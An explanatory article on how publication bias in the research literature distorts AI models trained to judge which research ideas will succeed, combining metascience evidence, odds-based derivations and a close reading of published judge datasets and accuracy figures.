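# Publication bias in the training of AI judges of research ideas

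## How AI judges learn from papers, and what papers leave out

An AI judge of research ideas is a model that reads research proposals and predicts, before anyone runs an experiment, which will work or which other researchers will come to value. Most of these judges learn from published papers, which are a biased sample of the research people do, because a study that finds what the researchers hoped for is much more likely to be published than one that finds nothing. Researchers in metascience, the study of how science works, have measured this bias for decades, mostly in psychology, the social sciences and medicine. Only much more recently have researchers begun to ask whether AI judges pick up the bias and how much harm it does there.

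### Choosing among ideas before running them

The demand for judges comes from research agents, which are programs built on language models that propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes systems that generate hundreds of candidate methods for a single goal, far more than anyone could test. Testing is the expensive part. One run on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition tasks that developers use to try out such agents, can take up to nine hours, according to *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *AIM* (2026), a paper on managing ideas in automated research, also identifies getting reliable evidence about an idea as the dominant cost, and adds that the evidence can still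 be noisy. A judge answers in seconds, so even a mediocre one could be useful, provided its errors are not all biased in the same direction.

The judge usually takes in a research goal and two ideas, each written as a short description, and outputs a label for the better one. In an example from Mule and colleagues, the goal is to detect modern cyber threats in heavy network traffic with few false alarms. One idea is a one-class support vector machine, an older statistical technique, and the other is a neural network that combines two standard kinds of layer. Two ideas for the same goal, with a label marking the one that did better, make up an idea pair. The simplest kind of training uses thousands of these pairs, and each one nudges the judge towards giving the recorded winner a higher probability. With goal g, ideas A and B and label y, training lowers −log P(y | g, A, B). The label y is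 the only term that represents how the ideas performed in practice, so the judge learns to reproduce the labels, whatever process produced them.

Language models often change their answer when the two ideas they are comparing swap places. Many researchers therefore score judges by swap-consistent accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if it is right in both orders. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. A score of 50% is therefore better than random guessing, and scores from papers that use different rules can't be compared directly.

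### Where the labels come from

A judge can learn from the outcomes that papers report. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a language model to extract the research goal, the competing methods and their scores from conference papers, mostly from the results tables. They paired methods only within a paper, because two papers may differ in settings unrelated to the ideas. The winner of a pair is the method that did better on more benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and scores that researchers use to compare methods. They removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, leaving 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 human-checked pairs for testing. Mule and colleagues instead took their scores from public leaderboards. That gave them 11,488 pairs, each tied to one benchmark, but this meant comparing methods across papers,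 whose settings may differ.

Other judges learn from signs of approval, such as citations and peer reviews. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and year and labelled the one with significantly more citations as the winner. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints, far more than anyone has extracted from results tables. Earlier groups trained models on peer reviewers' comments and scores. A judge of this sort reads titles and abstracts and learns which ideas other researchers will pick up and build on. Those ideas overlap with the ones that work, but an idea can collect citations without working very well.

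Logs of executed experiments are the newest source of training data. An agent writes and runs a program, and the log records the result, including any crash. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 497,056 such programs from agents working on 17 competition tasks. They deliberately kept the failures, because a model trained only on clean runs does worst on the buggy programs where an agent most needs help. Of their training programs, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% ran out of time or stopped early. Their model reads code and predicts what the program will print, so it is a borderline case of an AI judge. Zheng and colleagues also built their 18,438 comparisons from agents' logs, but they used only programs that ran successfully, so their data include better and worse scores and no crashes.

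Logs are attractive here because no author or editor filters what they record. But many of the failures in them are coding errors, such as a misspelt variable, which are not evidence against an idea. In the data of Ko and colleagues, just over half of the crashes come from three Python error types, which signal a bad value, a wrong data type or an undefined name. Programs that ran to the end and scored badly are the closest a log comes to showing that an idea failed. They are a minority of the recorded failures, or at least a separate group that one has to pick out.

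One use of the finished judge is to rank ideas so that only the best go on to execution, meaning the coding and running of the experiment. In a test reported in *IdeaReward* (2026), the judge chose one of seven candidate ideas for each of 60 topics, and two human experts compared its choices with those of other models. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the judge's choice in 81.6% of comparisons with a general-purpose reward model and 63.3% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 result was not statistically significant. Nobody ran the experiments, so the test measures agreement with experts' taste before execution.

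The judge can also supply a reward signal, the score that another model is trained to raise. Tong and colleagues had an idea generator write a group of ideas from the same starting paper. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Training then made the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners, without any experiments to test them. If a judge is only used to rank ideas, a bad pick wastes an experiment, but the result at least shows that the pick was bad. Using the judge for rewards trains its mistakes into the generator, where they remain until somebody tests the generator's ideas. Wen and colleagues proposed using their system both to rank ideas and to provide rewards.

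### Publication bias and the file drawer

A positive result supports the idea under test. In machine learning, that usually means the new method beats the baseline, the existing method it is compared with. In a null result, the expected effect or improvement does not appear. Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be written up, pass review and be published than null results from research of the same quality. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) includes this condition about quality. Without it, leaving out null studies simply because they were worse would count as bias.

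The file drawer is the body of finished studies that nobody published, most of them null. The standard reference is Rosenthal (1979), *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. Rosenthal described an extreme view in which journals hold the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the drawers back at the lab hold the other 95%. The 5% comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, which one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will pass by chance. This view assumes that every hypothesis in a field is false and every null result stays hidden, and Rosenthal treated it as a limiting case. He began by pointing out that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area went unreported, and he contributed a way to calculate how many hidden null results a conclusion could withstand.

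Directly measuring how many results go unpublished requires a list of studies made before the results came in. Franco and colleagues used such a list from TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, so every experiment on the list had already passed peer review and had a large enough sample. Franco and colleagues took the studies from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. For 221 studies, they could establish both the result and whether it had led to a paper. They sorted results into strong, mixed and null according to how the original researchers described them, reasoning that a researcher's own view of a result decides whether a paper follows.

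Of the 91 studies with strong results, 56 appeared in journals, compared with 10 of the 48 with null results. The abstract of the 2014 journal version reports this 40-point gap, along with a 60-point gap in whether the results were written up at all. Researchers wrote manuscripts for 87 of the studies with strong results and 17 of those with null results. The relative publication probability, which is the publication rate for strong results divided by the rate for null results, is about three here.

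Most of the filtering seems to happen when researchers decide whether to write up their results. Of the results that were written up, 56 of 87 strong ones (64%) and 10 of 17 null ones (59%) reached a journal. Seventeen null manuscripts are too few to rule out bias among editors, and researchers may hold back null results because they know what editors like. Franco and colleagues had detailed replies from 26 researchers who had never written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought null results could not get into a journal, and nine had moved on to other work. Two more published papers supporting their original hypothesis using smaller convenience samples after the TESS experiment failed, which is worse for later readers than publishing nothing.

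Null results made up 22% of the studies TESS ran but 9% of the journal articles that resulted. A person or AI judge that learned only from those articles would underestimate how common null results were by more than half.

This result covers one funder and one method, and most of the studies come from political science and psychology. Franco and colleagues argue that publication bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because TESS researchers had worked hard to get their data and so had more reason than most to publish a null result. That seems plausible, but they did not measure it. Evidence from drug trials is consistent with their argument. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

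Other studies count only published results. Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, measured how often more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 that said they had tested a hypothesis reported support for it. That frequency grew by over 22% in relative terms. It rose from 70% to 86%, according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, which also relays a clarification that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. Counts like these don't include the total number of studies run. A field could reach 86% by hiding failures, by reanalyzing data until it supported the hypothesis, or by testing hypotheses that were nearly certain to begin with, and the count alone doesn't show which happened.

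In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared standard psychology papers with registered reports. Journals accept registered reports based on their question and methods before the results exist, so the results cannot affect the decision. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

A little arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. If every result came out, the share of positive results would be

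π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05.

Even if every hypothesis were true (π = 1), a positive result rate of 96% would require power of 96%. Psychology studies are notorious for low power. Scheel had already described this mismatch in *Positive result rates in psychology*. So something must be removing null results from the standard literature or converting them into positive ones.

The 52-point gap is still an imperfect measure of publication bias, because authors chose the format themselves, and those who choose registered reports may be testing riskier claims. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both are a plausible factor. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons that found much smaller gaps: 79% positive against 64%, and 66% against 48%. In both, the comparison group mixed registered reports with studies whose authors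 had only filed a plan in advance, which is a weaker safeguard. It seems best to treat 52 points as the top of the range.

### Missing studies, selective reporting and false positives

People use "publication bias" loosely for several problems that affect a judge's training labels differently. Suppose a team tests a new trick for training neural networks. If the trick fails and the team doesn't publish, the study is missing and the judge has no idea pair to learn from. If the team tests the trick on eight benchmarks and reports only the five where it helped, that is selective reporting within a study. The judge still gets a pair, but the label might have been different if it came from a vote over all eight benchmarks. If the trick has no effect but came out ahead because of a lucky random seed, the result is a false positive, and the label is wrong even if the team honestly reported everything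 it did.

Franco and colleagues made much the same distinction in a 2014 talk, between bias across studies and bias within them. They pointed out that even researchers who pick at random which outcomes to report will mislead readers about false positives, because a reader who sees one test cannot know that there were six. Direct evidence is scarcer for selective reporting than for missing studies, because gathering it requires access to everything the researchers measured. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* used a study registry to get around this problem, and describes itself as the first direct evidence of selective reporting in psychology experiments.

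These problems also make each other worse. Suppose ten teams independently try a useless trick, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them sees an improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one team does and publishes, while the other nine don't publish their failures, the literature on the trick will consist of one wrong paper, even though no team did anything unusual. Adding failed attempts to the training data would help with the nine missing results, but only a rerun would expose the false positive.

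### What is known about machine learning

Very little of this evidence comes from machine learning, though Fanelli's earlier count, in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), includes computer science among its 20 disciplines. Overall, 84% of its 2,434 papers reported full or partial support for their hypothesis, ranging from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result in computer science were about twice those in space science, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.95 to 4.4, so the data are compatible with no difference. The sample also came from journal papers that declared a hypothesis, whereas machine-learning researchers publish largely at conferences and tend to present a method.

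McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. They found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, often by comparing against weak baselines. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they don't give a count.

Nobody seems to have started from a list of planned machine-learning experiments and checked which ones were published, as Franco and colleagues did for survey experiments. The field's relative publication probability is therefore unknown, and applying the figure of three to it is only a guess. The bias is probably worse in machine learning, because many experiments are quick and a researcher can try dozens of variants before writing about one. Unpublished results may therefore accumulate faster than in a field where each study needs a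 grant. Preprints let authors bypass editors, but that may not help much if authors do most of the filtering themselves, as in TESS.

Concern about how publication bias affects AI systems is recent and so far rests mostly on argument. In April, Lee (2026) argued in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models inherit the literature's skew toward positive results and may misjudge which research directions are viable. Lee acknowledged that the paper contains no empirical validation. In June, Chauhan (2026) used first-order estimates in *Dead Science Walking* to argue that automated research systems could amplify the skew at each stage of their work.

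AI judges trained on papers do see failures, because papers record many of them. Every comparison table includes methods that lost, and so does every ablation, a test in which researchers remove part of their own method to see what it contributed. Each of the 6,000 training pairs of Wen and colleagues contains, by construction, an idea that lost. But a baseline usually got into the table because it had once done well enough to earn its own paper, and the researchers who included it expected to beat it. A new idea that lost to an old baseline is much less likely to appear in a table, and that is the outcome a judge most needs to recognise when an agent gives it several hundred new ideas.

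## What a filtered record does to a trained predictor

Missing failures make an AI judge trained on papers too optimistic. If researchers withhold every kind of failure at the same rate, the judge overrates every idea but still ranks them correctly, but if they withhold some kinds much more often than others, it can prefer the worse of two ideas. Both conclusions follow from a short probability argument that applies to any type of model.

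### The published odds of success

Let X be the description of an idea. Let Y be 1 if the idea works and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if the result appears in a paper. Someone choosing experiments wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an idea with this description works. Papers contain only the cases where S = 1. Training pushes a judge to match the frequencies in those papers, so with enough of them it learns P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the success rate among published ideas that fit the description.

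Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) × P(Y = 1 | X) / P(S = 1 | X).

The equation for failures is the same, with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing the equation for successes by the equation for failures cancels P(S = 1 | X), the overall chance of publication. What remains is a statement about odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

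published odds = r(X) × true odds, where r(X) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, X).

The factor r(X) is the relative publication probability for ideas that fit description X. *How to be fair?* (2024), a paper on biased datasets about people, proves the same relation for data in which a person's group and outcome jointly affect whether their record is included. In the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, the odds of a strong result were 1.9. Because r was just under 3, the odds rose to 5.6 among journal articles.

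### When failures go missing at the same rate

Suppose that 20% of ideas work, and that 60% of successes and 10% of failures are published. Of 1,000 ideas, 200 work, and 120 of those are published. The other 800 fail, and 80 of those are published. A judge trained on these 200 papers is therefore trained on a success rate of 60%. The formula gives the same result, because the ratio of the publication rates, r, is 6, which turns true odds of 0.25 into published odds of 1.5.

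If r is 6 for every idea, multiplying by it never changes which of two ideas has the higher odds. The ranking survives, and only the predicted chances are wrong:

| True chance of success | Success rate in papers when r = 6 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 96% |

Multiplying the odds by r adds log r to the log-odds, so subtracting log 6, about 1.8, from the judge's log-odds recovers the true log-odds. Epidemiologists rely on this result in case-control studies, which sample sick and healthy people at different rates. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves that in logistic regression such sampling shifts the constant term by exactly the log of the ratio between the two sampling rates and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. It adds that recovering the true constant requires knowing those rates, so the size of the judge's correction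 has to come from evidence outside the published papers.

Estimates of r from other fields vary widely. Lee describes the comparison between registered reports and standard psychology papers as a controlled test. The odds of a positive result were 24 in standard papers and 0.79 in registered reports, so r would be about 31 if the test were controlled. The two comparisons with smaller gaps would both give an r of about 2. All these estimates also include the effect of authors presenting failures as successes. Even if r were constant across machine learning, there would currently be no good basis for choosing how much to subtract.

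An uncorrected judge that ranks ideas correctly is good enough for choosing the top ten from a list if they all cost the same to test, but not if their costs differ. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of working and another has a 30% chance but costs two and a half times as much. The more expensive idea is the better choice, with 0.12 expected successes per unit of cost against 0.10. With r at 6, the judge puts the chances at 40% and 72%, which makes the cheaper idea look better, at 0.40 against 0.29. The judge ranks the two ideas correctly by chance of success but still leads to the wrong choice, because comparing ideas with different costs requires calibration, the agreement between predicted chances and actual frequencies.

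Epidemiologists face the same limit in case-control studies, which sample people by outcome. According to *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022), this sampling preserves the odds ratio between two groups but not the difference or the ratio between their risks. In the example, the second idea's odds are 3.9 times the first's both before and after the filter, but the gap between their chances grows from 20 to 32 percentage points.

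### When some kinds of failure go missing more often

The predictor's ranking of ideas may no longer be correct if the publication rate for failures depends on the kind of idea. For example, there might be two kinds of idea, with 1,000 ideas of each kind and 60% of successes published in both.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 30% |
| Publication rate for failures | 2% | 20% |
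| Successes in papers | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
| Failures in papers | 18 of 900 | 140 of 700 |
| Relative publication probability r | 30 | 3 |
| Success rate in papers | 77% | 56% |

A judge trained on these papers rates kind A higher, although kind B works three times as often. Kind A might be a small change to a training recipe, which a researcher tries in an afternoon and forgets if it fails. Kind B might be a large test of a popular method, where a failure would interest other researchers. The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how r differs between kinds of machine-learning research. But a tenfold difference in r doesn't seem far-fetched, because researchers have more reason to write up a failure that used up a grant than one that took an afternoon.

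The order flips whenever the filter favours the worse kind by a larger factor than the better kind's true advantage in odds. Here kind B's true odds are 3.9 times kind A's, but kind A's r is 10 times kind B's, so the order flips. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) describes the same limit in a different field, where the data no longer determine the odds ratio once both the outcome and the exposure under study affect which cases enter the data.

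The problem would not be visible in totals for the whole field. Across the 2,000 ideas, the true success rate is 20%, while the papers contain 240 successes and 158 failures, a success rate of 60%. Both percentages are the same as in the example with a constant filter. Someone who knew only these totals would calculate that r is about 6 and subtract log 6 from the log-odds of every prediction. The corrected judge would then give kind A a 36% chance of success and kind B an 18% chance. These predictions are much less optimistic, but they still rank the two kinds in the wrong order.

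### Why more papers and held-out tests don't help

A hundred times as many papers would contain 6,000 successes and 1,800 failures of kind A, so the success rate would still be 77%. The 95% margin of error would shrink from about nine percentage points either way with 78 papers to about one with 7,800, but the judge's estimate would still be 67 points too high. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) states the general result for classifiers. As data accumulate, the error rate measured on labelled cases settles at the error rate for the labelled population, which can differ from the rate for everyone.

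Holding back some papers for testing doesn't reveal the error, because the held-back papers went through the same filter. Among them, 77% of kind A ideas worked, so the judge's prediction of 77% looks perfectly calibrated. A test on pairs also overstates the judge's accuracy. Suppose the test pairs each published idea of kind A with one of kind B and keeps only the pairs where exactly one worked. The kind A idea worked in 72% of these pairs, so a judge that always chooses kind A scores 72%, whichever idea comes first. Among pairs drawn from everything researchers tried, the same judge would be right 21% of the time, which is worse than chance.

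*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies this problem with data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers choose which reports to follow up, and only those reports have a recorded outcome, which is whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The researchers first altered the data so that the workers' confident dismissals were all correct. A model trained only on followed-up reports then did badly on the dismissed ones, but this was visible only in a test set that included them. With the real outcomes, adding the dismissed reports made no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers had dismissed few of them with much confidence. A strong filter may therefore do little damage in practice, but a test on filtered data can't show whether it has.

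This difficulty is common when people want to replace an existing way of making decisions. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve on. For research ideas, the existing system is the combined judgement of authors, reviewers and editors about what deserves to be written up.

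### Failures that appear as successes

So far we have assumed that failures are either missing or honestly labelled. Selective reporting can also turn a failure into a published success, which distorts the record differently. Suppose the true success rate is p, and authors publish everything but present a fraction f of failures as successes. The success rate in papers is then p + f(1 − p). If f is one half, a true rate of 20% appears as 60%, as in the first example, but a true rate of 50% appears as 75%, compared with 86% when failures are missing.

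*How to be fair?* proves in general that missing cases multiply the odds of success by a factor r, while flipped labels make the recorded probability a linear function of the true one. Both can inflate a field's success rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which correction is needed. Subtracting log r from the predicted log-odds corrects for missing failures but not for relabelled ones, and a real literature presumably contains both.

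Some published successes are honest mistakes. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, calculate the odds that a positive finding is true by multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio of its power to its false-positive rate. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the multiplier is 18. In exploratory research where 5% of hypotheses are true, only 49% of positive findings would then be true, even if every researcher followed good practice. Almudevar and Almudevar argue from this that low replication rates are not by themselves evidence of bad methods. They may be right, but a judge trained on such a field would still learn from wrong labels on about half of the "successes", even after a perfect correction for missing studies.

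### Why published effects are too large

The filter inflates the size of improvements as well as their frequency. A measured effect is the true effect plus noise, and the standard error is the typical size of that noise. The usual significance test divides the measured effect by its standard error to get a number called z, and counts the result as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A study of a small effect can pass only if the noise is large. If only the studies that pass are published, the published results will tend to overstate small effects.

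Suppose the true effect is exactly one standard error. Only 17% of studies would then find a significant result, and the average size of the effect in those studies is about 2.5 standard errors. The published effect is two and a half times too large, although no single study did anything wrong. The figure comes from a formula in van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. With θ for the true effect in standard errors and c for the threshold, the average excess is

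[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)],

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. Setting θ to 1 and c to 1.96 gives 1.49, to which one adds the true effect of 1. Researchers had noticed the exaggeration by 1978, according to *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017). Van Zwet and Cator supplied the first formal proof that it gets worse as power falls. They also plotted more than a million z-values from medical papers and found a striking shortage between −2 and 2. In 732 values from preliminary analyses, where authors had less reason to select, the distribution instead fell away steadily from zero.

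True effects of about one standard error are typical in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 randomised trials and estimated that the median trial had a true effect of 0.84 standard errors. That corresponds to 13% power and, for a significant result, a 2.9-fold exaggeration of the effect. For the quarter of trials with the strongest signals, the exaggeration was about 1.6-fold or less. In very weak studies, even the direction of a significant effect is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin in which power was 6%. Significant effects there were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them were in the wrong direction. In an idea pair, an effect in the wrong direction causes the worse idea to be labelled the winner.

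The exaggeration depends on noise, so it can also reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, one method might truly improve a score by 1 point, measured with a standard error of 1 point, while another improves it by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.5. After the significance filter, the first method's published gain would average 2.5 points and the second's about 2.0. A judge that learned from reported gains would favour the weaker method because its gain was measured less precisely.

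Machine-learning authors often need only to beat the baseline, with no significance test, which exaggerates results less than requiring significance would. If authors publish whenever the measured improvement is above zero, a true effect of one standard error appears, on average, about 1.3 times its real size, and a useless method appears to gain 0.8 standard errors. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) offers some evidence of this pattern in applied machine learning. It reports that, among published models that detect cognitive impairment from speech, those built on smaller samples report higher accuracy. Selective publication of noisy results would produce this trend, but so would overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training data. The paper attributes the trend to both.

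### Sample selection and selective labels

Economists face the same problem when they study wages, because they only observe wages for people with jobs. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) showed that the resulting bias works like leaving a variable out of a regression. Suppose the outcome is y = a + bx + u, where u is everything that x doesn't capture. Among the selected cases, the average outcome at a given x is a + bx plus the average of u for those cases. If that average of u is the same for every x, only the estimate of the constant a is wrong. If it changes with x, the regression attributes the effect of selection to x. These two cases correspond to an r that is constant and an r that varies with the idea.

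Heckman proposed estimating the extra term first and then adding it to the regression, and tried this on a model of women's labour supply. Estimating the term usually requires some information about the people who were not selected, such as the age and schooling of women without jobs. Unpublished studies are harder to correct for because the descriptions of their ideas are missing along with the results. Reweighting published results to stand in for the missing ones is difficult for the same reason.

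Statisticians call data missing not at random when the gaps depend on unobserved values. A null result that goes unpublished because it is null fits that definition. Chen and colleagues call the problem notoriously difficult and write that solving it typically takes additional information.

The closest parallel in machine learning is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, records show whether a defendant came back for trial only if the court released that defendant, so a model that predicts who will come back learns from people a court already trusted. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes an older version in medicine, called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

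The comparison with bail is imperfect because a court decides before anyone knows the outcome, whereas authors decide whether to publish after seeing it. Knowing everything the court knew would remove the bias from the bail data, but publication bias would remain even if we knew everything about an idea before its experiment, because the decision to publish depends on the result. Lakkaraju and colleagues also compared models with courts using a method that relied on some courts being more lenient than others. Some laboratories presumably publish more of their failures than others do, but the method works best when cases reach decision-makers more or less by chance, and nobody assigns ideas to laboratories at random.

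Bail is a much better match for an earlier step, when researchers choose which ideas to run. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a model trained on selective labels estimates outcomes for cases that a person has already judged promising. If researchers choose using only what a written description would contain, this doesn't harm the estimates for the ideas they chose. If they also use a quick pilot run or a hunch that is left out of the paper, published ideas will do better than their descriptions alone would justify. The several hundred candidates that an agent produces haven't been vetted this way.

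### When the filter does no harm

Even highly selective publication does not bias a judge if the decision to publish depends only on the description of the idea. In that case r(X) is 1 and the published odds equal the true odds. For example, a journal that selects papers only by topic, accepting just computer vision, does not change the success rate of vision ideas. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives the theorem that P(Y | X) can be recovered from the selected cases if and only if Y and S are independent given X. Registered reports are meant to meet this condition.

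Rankings can stay correct under much rougher conditions. If r lies between 3 and 6 for every idea, any two ideas whose true odds differ by more than a factor of two stay in the right order, and only pairs with closer odds can be reversed. If failures of the better kind of idea go missing more often than failures of the worse kind, the filter widens the gap between the two kinds and keeps their order. Comparisons between ideas of the same kind are also fairly safe, since those ideas probably have a similar r. Many judges are used this way, to help an agent choose among candidate methods for one goal.

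None of this helps where the record is empty, because a model that never sees outcomes for some group can only extrapolate to it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the extrapolation may be wrong. One area of machine learning has almost no record of plain failure. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), the review of fluid-flow research, McGreivy and Hakim also examined 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results and found 220 with only positive results, 12 with both positive and negative ones, and none with only negative ones. An agent's ideas may also differ from anything in print, which adds a second source of error. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents a method for evaluating a predictor when selective labels and a change of population occur together.

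Experiments are needed to show how closely a real judge follows these equations. Language models are also trained on text other than research papers, including forum threads where people complain about methods that didn't work, and this may pull their estimates towards the true odds. The derivation still holds for judges trained on pairs of ideas if Y means that the first idea beat the second and S means that the comparison appeared in a paper. But then r is unlikely to be constant even within one paper, because authors are more willing to publish a comparison that their own method won. It is above 1 when the first idea is the authors' own and below 1 when the second one is.

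## Judges trained on the winners and losers that papers report

A judge can get many published comparisons right without knowing which ideas work. Authors are more willing to publish a comparison that their own method won, so a judge can often pick the winner by recognising which idea was theirs. The two main judges trained on reported wins and losses each pick the published winner about 77% of the time, and nobody yet knows how much of that accuracy comes from this shortcut. The one direct test on unpublished research ideas has 33 pairs, too few to rule out guessing.

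### Where the filter enters

Wen and colleagues began with conference papers, which their authors had chosen to submit and reviewers had accepted. They left out papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" existing methods, presumably because such papers test old ideas instead of proposing new ones. That makes sense for collecting new ideas, but it probably also removed findings that a celebrated method does no better than a simple one.

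A language model then extracted methods and scores from each remaining paper. Both methods in a pair come from one paper, so the same authors chose both and hoped that one of them would win. Dropping ties removes more failures, because a new method that only ties with the baseline is a null result, and one of the few kinds that get published. The practical reason for dropping ties is that they have no winner to use as a label. The last step, a vote over at least three benchmarks, covers only benchmarks that the authors chose to report.

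Human checkers corrected test pairs in which the language model had invented scores or had treated higher perplexity as better, although perplexity measures error. They also removed pairs in which the authors had given one method an unfair set-up to mark an upper or lower limit on performance. These checks make the labels match the papers, but they can't supply what the papers leave out.

Mule and colleagues used Papers with Code, a public site of benchmark leaderboards that has since shut down. A leaderboard ranks methods from many papers, so the researchers who proposed the winning method often had no part in the loser's experiment. But a method still needs a paper to have an entry, and researchers whose method falls well short of the leaders have less reason to write one. Mule and colleagues also kept only pairs whose scores were one, two or three standard deviations apart, give or take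 0.2. No pair is closer than 0.8 standard deviations, so near-ties are missing here too. An agent that keeps refining one method will probably produce many candidates that differ by less than that.

### What the scores mean

Wen and colleagues' system combines a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a program that retrieves related papers. It was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs, all published after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the results. On 45 pairs from natural language processing, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority vote of human experts on 22 (48.9%). The "large margin" reported in the abstract is a difference of seven pairs, with 95% intervals of about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts.

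Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and tested it on three sets of data: held-out pairs from the same language-processing leaderboards; leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with papers from 2024 onwards; and the test pairs of Wen and colleagues.

| Judge | Same field | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
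|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Trained to output only the label | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to give reasons first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

These figures are swap-consistent accuracies, so a judge that guesses independently in each order scores 25%. A judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its answer when the order is swapped scores 50%, as does one with a fixed but irrelevant rule, such as preferring whichever idea comes first alphabetically. Training that only makes a model ignore order can therefore raise its score from 25% to 50%. The untrained model scored 3.6%, far below both levels, because it mostly chose by position.

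Swap-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same answer in both orders, multiplied by its accuracy on those pairs. On the same-field test, most of the trained judges were consistent on more than 85% of pairs. If the label-only judge was also consistent on 85% of pairs from other fields, its swap-consistent accuracy of 45.7% there means it was right on 54% of the consistent pairs. If it was consistent on only 60%, it was right on 76% of them. So the 45.7% could reflect little more than guessing or fairly good judgment. Training did bring a small model level with GPT-5 in other fields, which is useful to anyone who has to pay for the answers.

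Chance seems to be about 50% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues, who describe untrained models such as OpenAI's o3 as no better than random guessing. Mule and colleagues cite a score of 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1 with retrieval. The judge trained on another group's data scored 67.5%, which is a real improvement but below the 77% that Wen and colleagues got by training on pairs built in the same way as the test. Some of that difference may be skill at reading that particular kind of pair.

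### The proposed-method shortcut

Suppose the authors' own method wins 90% of the published comparisons in which it appears. A judge that always picks the authors' method is then right on 90% of those pairs. Now suppose an agent uses this judge on everything it tries, and only 30% of its new ideas beat the baseline. The judge still picks the new idea every time, so it is right 30% of the time, while always picking the baseline would be right 70% of the time. These numbers are invented and fairly extreme. By the odds relation derived earlier, a win would have to be 21 times as likely to be published as a loss to turn a 30% win rate into a published rate of 90%. If a win were 6 times as likely to be published, the published rate would be 72%.

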